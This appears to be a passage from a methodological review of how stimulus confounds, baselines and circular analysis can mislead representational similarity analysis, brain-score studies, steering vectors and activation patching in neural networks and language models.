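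Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrated such a confound by adding a single pixel to every picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The pixel's position indicated the picture's category. A network trained on these pictures classified them almost perfectly, but performed near chance without the pixel. The researchers had chosen the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in a normally trained network. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the normally trained one was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the normally trained network's distances.

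They then replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system, of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. This time the cue was a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, positioned according to the macaques' RDM. Networks that relied entirely on the patch had about the same RSA score with the macaques as normally trained networks did.

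*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, reports the statistics behind this result. The difference between the two kinds of network was not significant (p = 0.38), which alone does not show that their scores were equal. But when the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually instead of averaging within categories, the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones.

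The macaque result shows that a misleading score is possible, but not that it is likely. Dujmović and colleagues fitted the patch positions to the macaques' RDM, and the macaques had seen the images without patches. The last experiment partly answers this objection because it did not use brain data to place the cue. The images showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers put the pixels for animate categories near each other and away from those for objects, and within the animate group they put faces near faces and bodies near bodies. Networks trained on these pixels again matched the RSA score of normal networks, this time with human IT (p = 0.65 for the difference). Random positions gave significantly lower scores.

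So on these images, a network can reach the usual score with human IT if its responses follow the broad hierarchy of categories, whichever features produce them. Shape, colour and texture probably all follow that hierarchy to some extent, since dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in all three. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which confounds, if any, explain published results. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they call for studies that alter the images to remove suspected confounds.

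Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment of this kind on data from the same macaques. They tested how well networks predict the neurons' responses, rather than using RSA, and found that a good part of the networks' success came from the images' backgrounds and not from the objects. This confound was already in the data and had not been added deliberately to demonstrate the problem.

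Some philosophers would say that the pattern of similarities is the representation, so two systems with the same RDM represent the stimuli in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern depends on which stimuli are used. On this view, systems A and B would have the same representation of sheep, pigs, rulers and knives, but different representations once a snake is added to the set.

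### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also have similar RDMs because neither has changed the input much. Photographs that resemble each other pixel by pixel produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and 20 images from CIFAR-10. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to the trained weights. In the first layer, CKA was 0.99 between the random networks but only 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

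Their correction treats the similarity of the inputs as a nuisance variable and regresses it out. They calculate a similarity matrix K⁰ from the pixels, find the multiple α of it that best fits a network's similarity matrix K, and subtract:

K′ = K − αK⁰

They do the same for the other network, adjust what remains so that the matrices stay mathematically valid, and then calculate CKA. The score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained networks now score higher, as expected.

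To test whether the correction helps in other layers, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks, which they made by adding noise to the trained weights or by shuffling them. The table shows the CKA results for five of the network's eight blocks of layers.

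| Block | Standard CKA: noise / shuffled | Corrected CKA: noise / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction makes a large difference in blocks 3 and 4, but neither version detects much from block 5 onwards. The trained networks may really differ there, since they learned to recognise different things. The correction also raises RSA's average share of detected pairs from 2% to 25% against the noisy networks and from 15% to 26% against the shuffled ones.

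Subtracting pixel similarity does not remove other similarities inherited from the images. Two photographs of grass taken from different angles may share few pixel values but much of their texture, and a random network may still respond to them similarly. What to subtract also depends on the question. Pixel similarity is a confound when studying what training has added, but it is part of the answer when studying whether two networks preserve the layout of an image.

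### Equivalent codes with different similarities

A confounded stimulus set can make different systems look alike. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which systems that carry the same information look different. This can happen when the stimuli have a symmetry, like directions around a circle. Rotating the circle by some angle gives the same set of directions, so a code for direction can start at any point on the circle.

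In their example, four units respond to a direction x. Their preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, where φ is an arbitrary offset. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between x and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative.

Take the four stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. With an offset of 0°, each stimulus activates one unit, with an activation of 1. No two stimuli share an active unit, so the similarity between any two of them, calculated by multiplying their activations and adding up the products, is 0. With an offset of 45°, each stimulus falls halfway between two preferred directions and activates both units at cos 45° ≈ 0.71. The stimuli at 0° and 90° now share the unit that prefers 45°, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. For any offset between 0° and 90°, the similarity of neighbouring stimuli is:

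sin φ × cos φ

This rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, while opposite stimuli always have a similarity of 0.

The information stays the same throughout. Call the activations h₁ to h₄. Units 1 and 3 prefer opposite directions, so at most one of them is active at a time, and the difference between them restores the full cosine:

h₁ − h₃ = cos(x − φ) and h₂ − h₄ = sin(x − φ)

These two numbers identify x exactly at every offset, and a later layer can correct for φ by adjusting its weights. But on these four stimuli, the CKA between the codes with offsets of 0° and 45° is 0.82, whereas identical similarity matrices would give 1.

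The choice of stimuli can also hide the effect. For any two offsets strictly between 0° and 90°, the RDMs of these four stimuli correlate perfectly, because opposite stimuli are always further apart than neighbours and a correlation ignores how much further. Stimuli at other angles could reveal the difference. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found the effect in networks trained to encode images, and showed that training can make such a code drift, changing its similarity matrix over time.

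The argument does not apply to every use of the code. If a task treats some directions as special, such as when most edges in a scene are vertical or horizontal, the offset is a real difference between two systems and may affect performance. A similarity matrix also stays the same if turning the stimuli only rotates the activations. So a low RSA score may not reflect a real difference when the stimuli have a symmetry and the units respond nonlinearly to it, but this is no reason to dismiss low scores in general.

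### Simple features that dominate the distances

RSA gives most weight to whatever changes the activations most, which may not be what most affects the system's output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a small network learned two independent yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs, an easy one that was linear and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and performed the same kind of final step on each. In the layer just before the output, however, the easy classification accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard one for about 5%.

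Squared distances in an RDM reflect this imbalance. In a balanced set of stimuli, the squared distance between two that differ only in the easy classification will on average be about ten times that between two that differ only in the hard one, ignoring the rest of the variance. The researchers compared this network with others that had learned only one of the tasks. It looked very similar to the easy-task networks and very different from the hard-task ones, although it had learned both tasks equally well. Networks trained on several hard tasks even resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

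This happens partly because networks usually learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Teaching the network the hard task first narrowed the gap. It also happens because there are more ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For instance, a network can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on by placing its internal boundaries in different positions, and each placement produces a different pattern of similarities. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, and also for features that are more common in the training data. Two language models could therefore have a high RSA score because both encode a few common, simple features, even if the rest of what they compute differs.

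Researchers can check whether a few features account for a score. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found a correlation of 0.55 between people's similarity judgements of objects and those derived from an image-recognition network, then broke both down into separate dimensions. A few of the network's dimensions matched a human one closely, with correlations of up to 0.80, and the match was weaker for the rest. But it took 40 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the match, so a handful of simple features could not have produced it.

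### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is a stimulus set in which the suspected properties do not vary together. In an fMRI experiment on sentence meaning, 30 people read 108 sentences, divided into six groups of 18. The sentences within a group share a core vocabulary, and some pairs differ mainly in who does what to whom. The researchers compared the similarities between sentences in brain activity with those in several models. The simplest model averaged a sentence's word vectors, ignoring word order. The others included six transformer language models and a "hybrid" model that explicitly labels each word's role.

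Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the brain's language areas, and the transformers did no better than the word average. Most pairs came from different groups, so vocabulary alone could distinguish them. Across the 918 pairs within groups, the correlation was −0.20 for the word average, −0.05 for the transformers and 0.07 for the hybrid. From the overall result alone, a reader could have concluded that all the models represent sentences somewhat as the brain does. However, the correlations within groups are small, and pairs with swapped roles favour the hybrid because it was designed to label roles, so the result is better evidence against word averaging than for the hybrid.

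Partial correlation is the usual choice when a confound remains in the stimuli. The researcher makes an RDM for the confound, such as the difference in length between each pair of sentences, and removes what it predicts. If r is the correlation between the RDMs of two systems, and a and b are their correlations with the confound's RDM, the partial correlation is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.6 and a = b = 0.7, this gives 0.11 / 0.51, or about 0.22. Like any regression control, partial correlation removes only what the researcher has measured. The sentence experiment controlled for differences in length, but the brain RDMs still had a striking grid pattern, because any two long sentences produced similar responses. A difference in length can't capture this, since it is 0 both for two long sentences and for two short ones. The researchers found the pattern by looking at the matrices,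 then also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair. Their main results hardly changed.

A noise ceiling shows how much room a model has to improve. When comparing models with brains, researchers often estimate it from how well different people's brains match. Lampinen and colleagues warn against treating everything above that ceiling as noise. Two people, like the networks trained on hard tasks, may compute the same thing in incompatible ways. A model could then reach the ceiling by matching only the simple features they share.

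A permutation test estimates how high the score would be by chance. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the stimulus labels of one RDM, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the correlation each time. An ordinary significance test would treat the distances as independent, although each stimulus contributes to several of them. Among the 24 possible orders of the sheep, pig, ruler and knife, four give a correlation of at least 0.97, so p is 4/24 ≈ 0.17 and the score is not significant. But a significant result would not rule out a confound, because shuffling the labels also destroys any similarity that comes from shape or length.

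Studies of artificial networks use these remedies unevenly. Zeman and colleagues used crossed images and statistically removed the remaining overlap between shape and category. Cui and colleagues used regression and compared trained networks with random ones, which is a stricter test than shuffling labels because a random network still receives the real images. Dujmović and colleagues used a noise ceiling to show how high their pixel networks scored. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of tasks, which shows how much two networks with the same training resemble each other. None of the four studies combines all the remedies or compares language models on texts built to separate meaning from wording.

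### Do language models match the brain?

Researchers have often reported that language models resemble the human brain. The usual evidence is a brain score, which measures how well a model's activations predict brain activity when both receive the same text. It relies on regression instead of RDMs, but the stimuli can mislead it in the same way. A common version is:

R² = 1 − (error of the model's predictions / error when always predicting the average)

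Both errors are mean squared differences on data not used to fit the regression. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues computed brain scores for 43 models on three datasets. OpenAI's language model GPT2-XL scored highest, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2, may be optimised to predict the next word.

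In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same datasets, concentrating on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. Most passages were four sentences long, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had randomly assigned sentences to one set for fitting the regression and another for testing it, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A regression can therefore predict the scan for a test sentence from information about which passage the sentence comes from.

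To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model using only which passage each scan belonged to and how close together the scans were, with no access to the text. With random splits, it outperformed GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Keeping each passage entirely in one set removed this shortcut and almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Layer scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

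Even with proper splits, simple properties of the text explained much of what remained. A GPT2-XL with random weights had predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and some researchers had suggested that the transformer design is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the activity better than any combination that included the random network. The network's activations reflect both properties without training, because the network gives each position its own vector and the researchers sum the activations of all the words in a sentence, which gives longer sentences larger totals.

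For the trained GPT2-XL, sentence length, position and word vectors that ignore context accounted for most of the brain score. The meaning of words in context and the structure of the sentence added a little. When other researchers altered the sentences they gave to GPT2-XL but kept the brain recordings the same, they similarly found that the match depended mainly on the content words, and much less on word order or on words such as "the" and "of". Understanding a sentence requires knowing what its words mean, so word meaning is not a confound in the way that sentence length is. But a match that rests mostly on single words is weak evidence that the model and the brain combine words in the same way.

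Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They found that position and word rate (how many words a person reads or hears in a given time) did about as well as trained language models and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. They also say that many studies in the field avoid these problems.

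Nastase (2025), who co-wrote *Keep it real*, reviewed the preprint under his own name in *Open reviews*. He agrees that the random splits were a mistake and that some well-known results depended on them, but he objects to extending the criticism to the whole field. He lists more than a dozen studies that kept neighbouring data together or tested on entirely new stories, though he admits he chose them from work he knew. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for word rate. One of the disputed results, that models which predict words better also predict brain activity better, has reappeared in a dataset with about 100 people and in another with five hours of stories per person. The reanalysed datasets had 5 to 10 participants each and mostly short, simple texts, which may make it hard for a language model to show an advantage over sentence length.

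Two 2026 reanalyses by one author compared language models with much stronger controls, using brain recordings of people following films, stories and a podcast. The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, the model's own activations shifted in time, and activations for shuffled words. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set four requirements for alignment. The model must predict brain activity better than every control, reproduce the pattern of responses across recording sites, lose accuracy selectively when a particular language property is removed, and come reasonably close to how well brain recordings match each other. None of the 146 combinations of data and model met all four. A simulated signal did, so the test can be passed. When one recording session stood in for the model, it also reproduced the response pattern of another session in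 744 of 864 comparisons.

The other reanalysis, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), was more favourable. Looking at prediction alone, Jia found that language models beat all the controls in 67 of 432 comparisons (16%). This better result may be due to differences in the data. Over 90% of the prediction tests in the earlier reanalysis used MEG, while all of Jia's comparisons used electrodes inside the skull.

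The 16% is hard to interpret. Each comparison is between the model and the best of up to nine kinds of control. If the model and the controls were interchangeable, the model would still win about one time in ten, so 16% is only modestly above chance. But some of the controls are language-model activations, taken from a different layer or computed from text in the wrong order, so a model that loses to one of them may still share information about language with the brain. The eight models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

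Other evidence favours a real match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between models and fMRI responses remain after reducing the number of dimensions, so the large number of activations does not by itself explain them. The correlations also remain with other measures of similarity, and they appear only in models trained on human language. Sentence position alone is unlikely to explain this specificity to human language, because a model trained on other sequences should encode position too. The specificity could still reflect a match based mainly on word meaning.

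A model can also match individual brain regions without reproducing how those regions relate to one another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tested whether vision models that match one brain region also show that region's characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions. These patterns are highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them. According to the study, a conventional score may be enough for predicting brain activity, but treating the network as a model of the visual cortex requires more evidence.

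*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond correlation by training some language models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language, and comparing them with models trained in a way that preserved the match. The models that lost the match did worse on linguistic tasks, and this held across several models and datasets. This suggests that whatever produces the match is useful for language, which would be surprising if the match came only from sentence position or slow drift in the scanner. The result does not identify what produces the match, since removing information about word meaning could lower both the match and performance on linguistic tasks.

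## Steering and patching activations

An experimenter can change any activation in an artificial network without changing the others at that layer. Brain researchers rarely have this precision, because an injury or an electric current usually affects many cells at once. Even if adding an anger direction makes a model write angrily, it may still matter which texts the direction came from.

The texts still matter, because steering adds the whole direction. Suppose the angry texts differ from the neutral ones both in anger and in keywords, so that d = a + k. Adding d to the activations h with strength α gives:

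h + αd = h + αa + αk

A larger α increases both parts, and no value of α removes k alone. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts pair "young" with "woman" and "old" with "man", steering towards old age also changes the person's gender. Balancing the pairs fixes this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the limit more generally. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers cannot recover either one separately.

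Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, showed how a direction comes to encode prompt format. They studied function vectors, which are built from attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the few heads that most affect the model's answers on a task. They built vectors for "give the opposite" from 50 prompts in each of three formats: English, French and English multiple choice. The method doesn't subtract a control condition, so each vector keeps whatever its prompts have in common, including their format.

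They then added the vectors to Llama 3.1 70B on English prompts that mixed opposites with French translations. For the word "salty", the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of what appear to be the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The French effect was negligible in the smaller models.

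A steering direction can also encode the answer label. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", so it even accepted the step from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". They built a vector from the difference between activations on successes and failures. Applying it only to the kinds of problem the model got wrong raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but applying it to 500 problems of the kinds the model already solved produced false "contradiction" answers and cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%.

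Adding a constant to the label's output score repaired the failures as well as the steering vector did. Steering only at the final label also worked, while steering only during the written-out reasoning had no effect. These results are strong evidence that the vector changes the label rather than the reasoning. But the harm to other problems may depend on the steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the failures without harming the rest, yet they list 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at three weaker settings. If those figures are right, the model already scored the two kinds of problem differently, and a label bias of the right size corrected its threshold.

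### Patching between two sentences

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls the family of methods to which it belongs the gold standard for finding which components affect a behaviour. Consider two prompts that differ in one name:

- clean: "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to"
- corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to"

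The expected answer is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. She then runs it on the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's activations with those from the clean run. If the answer moves towards "Mary", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

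To measure the effect, she uses the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference (LD) is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so the component restores half of the difference between the two runs. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change LD.

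Length, topic and layout cannot explain the result because they are the same in both prompts. But the prompts differ both in which name is repeated, John or Mary, and in whether that name was introduced first or second.

Researchers have also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the word with a similar one. They tested the language model GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. With replaced words, this peak hardly appeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. A higher peak is not necessarily wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the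 sharper result.

Zhang and Nanda's better evidence against using noise comes from sentences like the one about John and Mary. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After the repeated name was replaced, they kept this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but after noise was added, they divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored the activations of the heads that normally direct the copying heads. This fully recovered the logit difference after replacement (an effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Scrambled photographs are a similarly imperfect baseline in brain research.

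Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists. The results also depend on which words are replaced. Replacing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three copying heads, while changing both names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every variant of the method.

Patching studies now routinely use matched pairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that supplies a fixed counterpart for every input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, includes a minimally different prompt in the basic procedure and notes that researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) studies models that process images and text, and its text experiments keep the image fixed and change one word or expression in the prompt.

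Such pairs help only if they isolate the variable being studied. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with two kinds of counterpart, one that changes the letter of the correct answer and one that changes its content. One kind alone could not separate choosing an answer from choosing its letter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges a similar confound in its prompts, which include an authority's statement in favour of one answer. Changing which answer the authority favours also changes whether the authority agrees with the answer that the model is explaining.

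### Does steering work better in larger models?

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited four neuroscience-style claims in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The claims were about steering towards concepts, neurons tuned to numbers, a map of the world, and neurons specialised for a language.

To steer models toward a concept such as Paris, Wu and colleagues subtracted the mean activations on ten neutral sentences from those on sentences about the concept. They first followed a common procedure, adding the raw difference at the same layer and strength in each model and measuring the probability of the concept word. The effect grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models. This result could easily have led someone to conclude that steerability emerges with size, though Wu and colleagues do not attribute that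 claim to earlier researchers.

The same raw strength is a different intervention in each model. Compared with the length of the activation vector, written ‖h‖, the length of the added vector varied between 0.12 and 0.27 with no clear relation to model size. To make the interventions comparable, Wu and colleagues used:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

With c = 0.25, the change is a quarter of the length of h in every model.

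They also required the Paris direction to make words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" more probable relative to words for Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither. Both city directions contain whatever distinguishes sentences about cities from neutral ones, so comparing their effects largely cancels out that shared part. The random directions show the effect of a disturbance of the same size.

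The results also depended on the layer and steering strength. Stronger steering helped up to a point, then damaged the output. Wu and colleagues therefore chose the layer and strength using three quarters of 24 concepts and scored the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out. The table shows the share of concepts that passed. The columns come from different procedures, so the percentages are not directly comparable across columns.

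| Qwen3 model | Layer and strength fixed in advance | Chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
| 14B | 25% | 75% |

The fixed layer was two thirds of the way through each network, while the selected layer was always at about 80%. Someone who saw only the left-hand column might have concluded that steering stops working in larger models.

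After these corrections, steering had a significant effect in all five models. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, but that interval reflects only variation between concepts, not between models. The average effects, from the smallest model to the largest, were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The slope of a line fitted to these five numbers has an interval of roughly −4 to 4, so they provide very little evidence about scaling. Wu and colleagues rightly say only that they detected no trend.

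They also conclude that correcting any one of the units, the measure, or the choice of layer and strength removes the apparent growth. Their follow-up does not fully test this, because all four versions already correct the measure by using the stricter comparison of Paris with Tokyo. Only the units and the choice of layer and strength vary. None of the versions shows a significant trend, which suggests that correcting the measure is enough. The follow-up does not show whether comparable units alone would have been enough.

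These controls still leave a confound in the sentences. Many of the sentences about Paris name the city, and the measure counts related words, so a direction for that vocabulary could pass all three tests. Wu and colleagues suggest building directions from sentences that omit the names and measuring the effect without relying on particular words. In one of their examples, moderate steering moved a story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, while stronger steering produced mostly repetitions of "Parisian" and "Paris France".

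### Selecting and testing on the same data

Choosing the layer with one set of concepts and testing it on another avoids circular analysis, which uses the same data to select what to study and to measure the effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since the main claims of some may not have depended on the circular analysis.

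He and colleagues used a separate localizer scan when they compared animals with tools, so they did not select a brain region and measure its response with the same data. Using the same data for both can produce a large spurious effect. Suppose 10,000 neurons respond at random, with a standard deviation of 1, to ten sentences about Paris and ten neutral ones. The true difference is 0 for every neuron, but the measured differences have a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45, and the largest will typically be about 1.7. A researcher who relies on the same sentences to measure that neuron's response would wrongly conclude that it is selective for Paris. Its expected difference on new sentences is 0.

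Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with fMRI data from people who judged whether pictured objects were animate or, in another task, pleasant. They used all the data to select points in inferior temporal cortex that differed between any two conditions, then split the data into training and test halves. Decoders identified both the object's category and the task with over 90% accuracy, but they did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain data. When the points were selected using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task. Category remained decodable at about 75%, so the circular analysis had inflated the category effect and produced a spurious task effect.

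Wu and colleagues found a similar drop in a language model. They measured each neuron's selectivity for a concept with d′, which, like Cohen's d, is in units of standard deviation. The most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to find them and about 2 on new ones. Several concepts fell below the level that pseudo-concepts reached. New sentences would not expose a confound shared with the old ones. Holding one of the selected neurons at a high value damaged the output without producing the concept, but directions that combine many neurons did steer the model.

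The selection rule can also determine the kind of neuron that researchers find. Wu and colleagues recorded neurons' responses to "The number is" followed by each number from 1 to 40. They first ranked the neurons by the linear correlation between response and number, and the responses of every top neuron rose or fell steadily as the number increased. This ranking misses a neuron whose response peaks in the middle of the range and falls equally on both sides, because its correlation is 0. The researchers then ranked the neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can bend, predicted their responses to numbers not used to fit it. Among the top 30 neurons in this ranking, 13% to 43% had bell-shaped responses in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but at most 10% did in the Qwen models.

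Bell-shaped neurons might respond to particular digits rather than to number, so Wu and colleagues wrote each number both as "17" and as "seventeen" and correlated each neuron's responses to the two formats. The average correlation for bell-shaped neurons was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In the Qwen models, the average for bell-shaped neurons ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. These results support some tuning to number beyond the form of the digits, but random neurons show much of the same correlation. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect how common each number is in text, because small numbers tend to be more common in both formats.

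Wu and colleagues' results on language depended on how they selected neurons. They switched off neurons linked to Chinese or English and measured how much worse the model predicted each language. When they ranked neurons by estimated influence on prediction, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. With both effects added together, removing neurons harmed the language they were linked to more than the other in all 17 models. When the researchers ranked neurons by activity instead, each separate effect was significant in seven of the nine models they tested.

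The world map experiment gave the most consistent result. In every model, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of 45 cities, explaining 43% to 68% of the variation for held-out cities. With shuffled coordinates, they explained almost none. Wu and colleagues attribute this robustness to the fact that the method did not intervene on or select neurons, and suggest that strict controls make little difference to pure decoding. This suggestion goes too far, because probes for harm and evaluation failed once researchers controlled the texts. Cities in the same region also share languages and topics, so a probe might predict rough coordinates from regional associations, and the test with shuffled coordinates cannot rule this out.

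### Whether a component matters and what it does

Even a well-controlled intervention can show a component's causal relevance without showing its causal role, in Hu and colleagues' terms. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing activations to make a model refuse requests. This shows that changing those activations affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new ways of getting around refusals.

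Hu and colleagues illustrate the gap with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts their song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. The opposite error can occur in language models. When researchers remove an attention head, later components sometimes compensate, so a head that normally matters may appear unimportant.

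The heads that most affect an answer may also differ from those that represent the concept most consistently. Opiełka and colleagues crossed seven concepts with three formats and used RSA to find heads whose activations grouped prompts by concept regardless of format. In each of four models, at most four of the top 20 heads by this measure were also among the top 20 by patching. Vectors from the RSA heads usually had smaller effects than vectors from the patching heads when the formats matched, but their effects were more consistent when the format changed. For "salty", they raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format they came from.

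Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify a component's role by stating the operation they think it performs and finding an intervention for which competing explanations predict different results. Suppose patching shows that a component matters in the sentence about John and Mary. It might carry the repeated name or that name's position in the opening clause. The researcher can run "When Mary and John went to the office, Mary gave a book to" and copy the component's activations into the original clean run, where John is repeated. The new prompt repeats a different name, but that name still comes first in the opening clause. The model's answer should therefore move from "Mary" towards "John" if the component carries the name, and remain "Mary" if it carries the position.

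## Whether a result holds for other stimuli and beats a null model

Matched texts, crossed factors and interventions help a researcher interpret her results on the stimuli she chose, but her conclusion usually covers other stimuli too. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, give the example of a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would report that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called the mistake behind many such reports the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers had tested whether their results would hold for other participants but assumed that they would hold for other words.

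### Stimuli as a sample

Suppose nouns and verbs produce the same response on average, but responses to individual words within each class vary with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher picks eight nouns and eight verbs, the two averages will differ by chance, typically by about √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5. This is a real difference between those two sets of words, so adding participants only makes it more certain.

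Say she tests 100 people, whose individual noun–verb differences also vary with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring measurement noise, the standard error of the average difference depends on what she wants to generalise to:

- other people, same words: √(1/100) = 0.1
- other people, other words: √(1/100 + 2/8) ≈ 0.51

The usual analysis uses 0.1, so it treats any difference above about 0.2 as significant at the 5% level. Chance alone produces a difference that large in about 70% of such experiments.

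Clark's remedy was to calculate two F statistics, F₁ with participants as the random sample and F₂ with words as the random sample, and combine them:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

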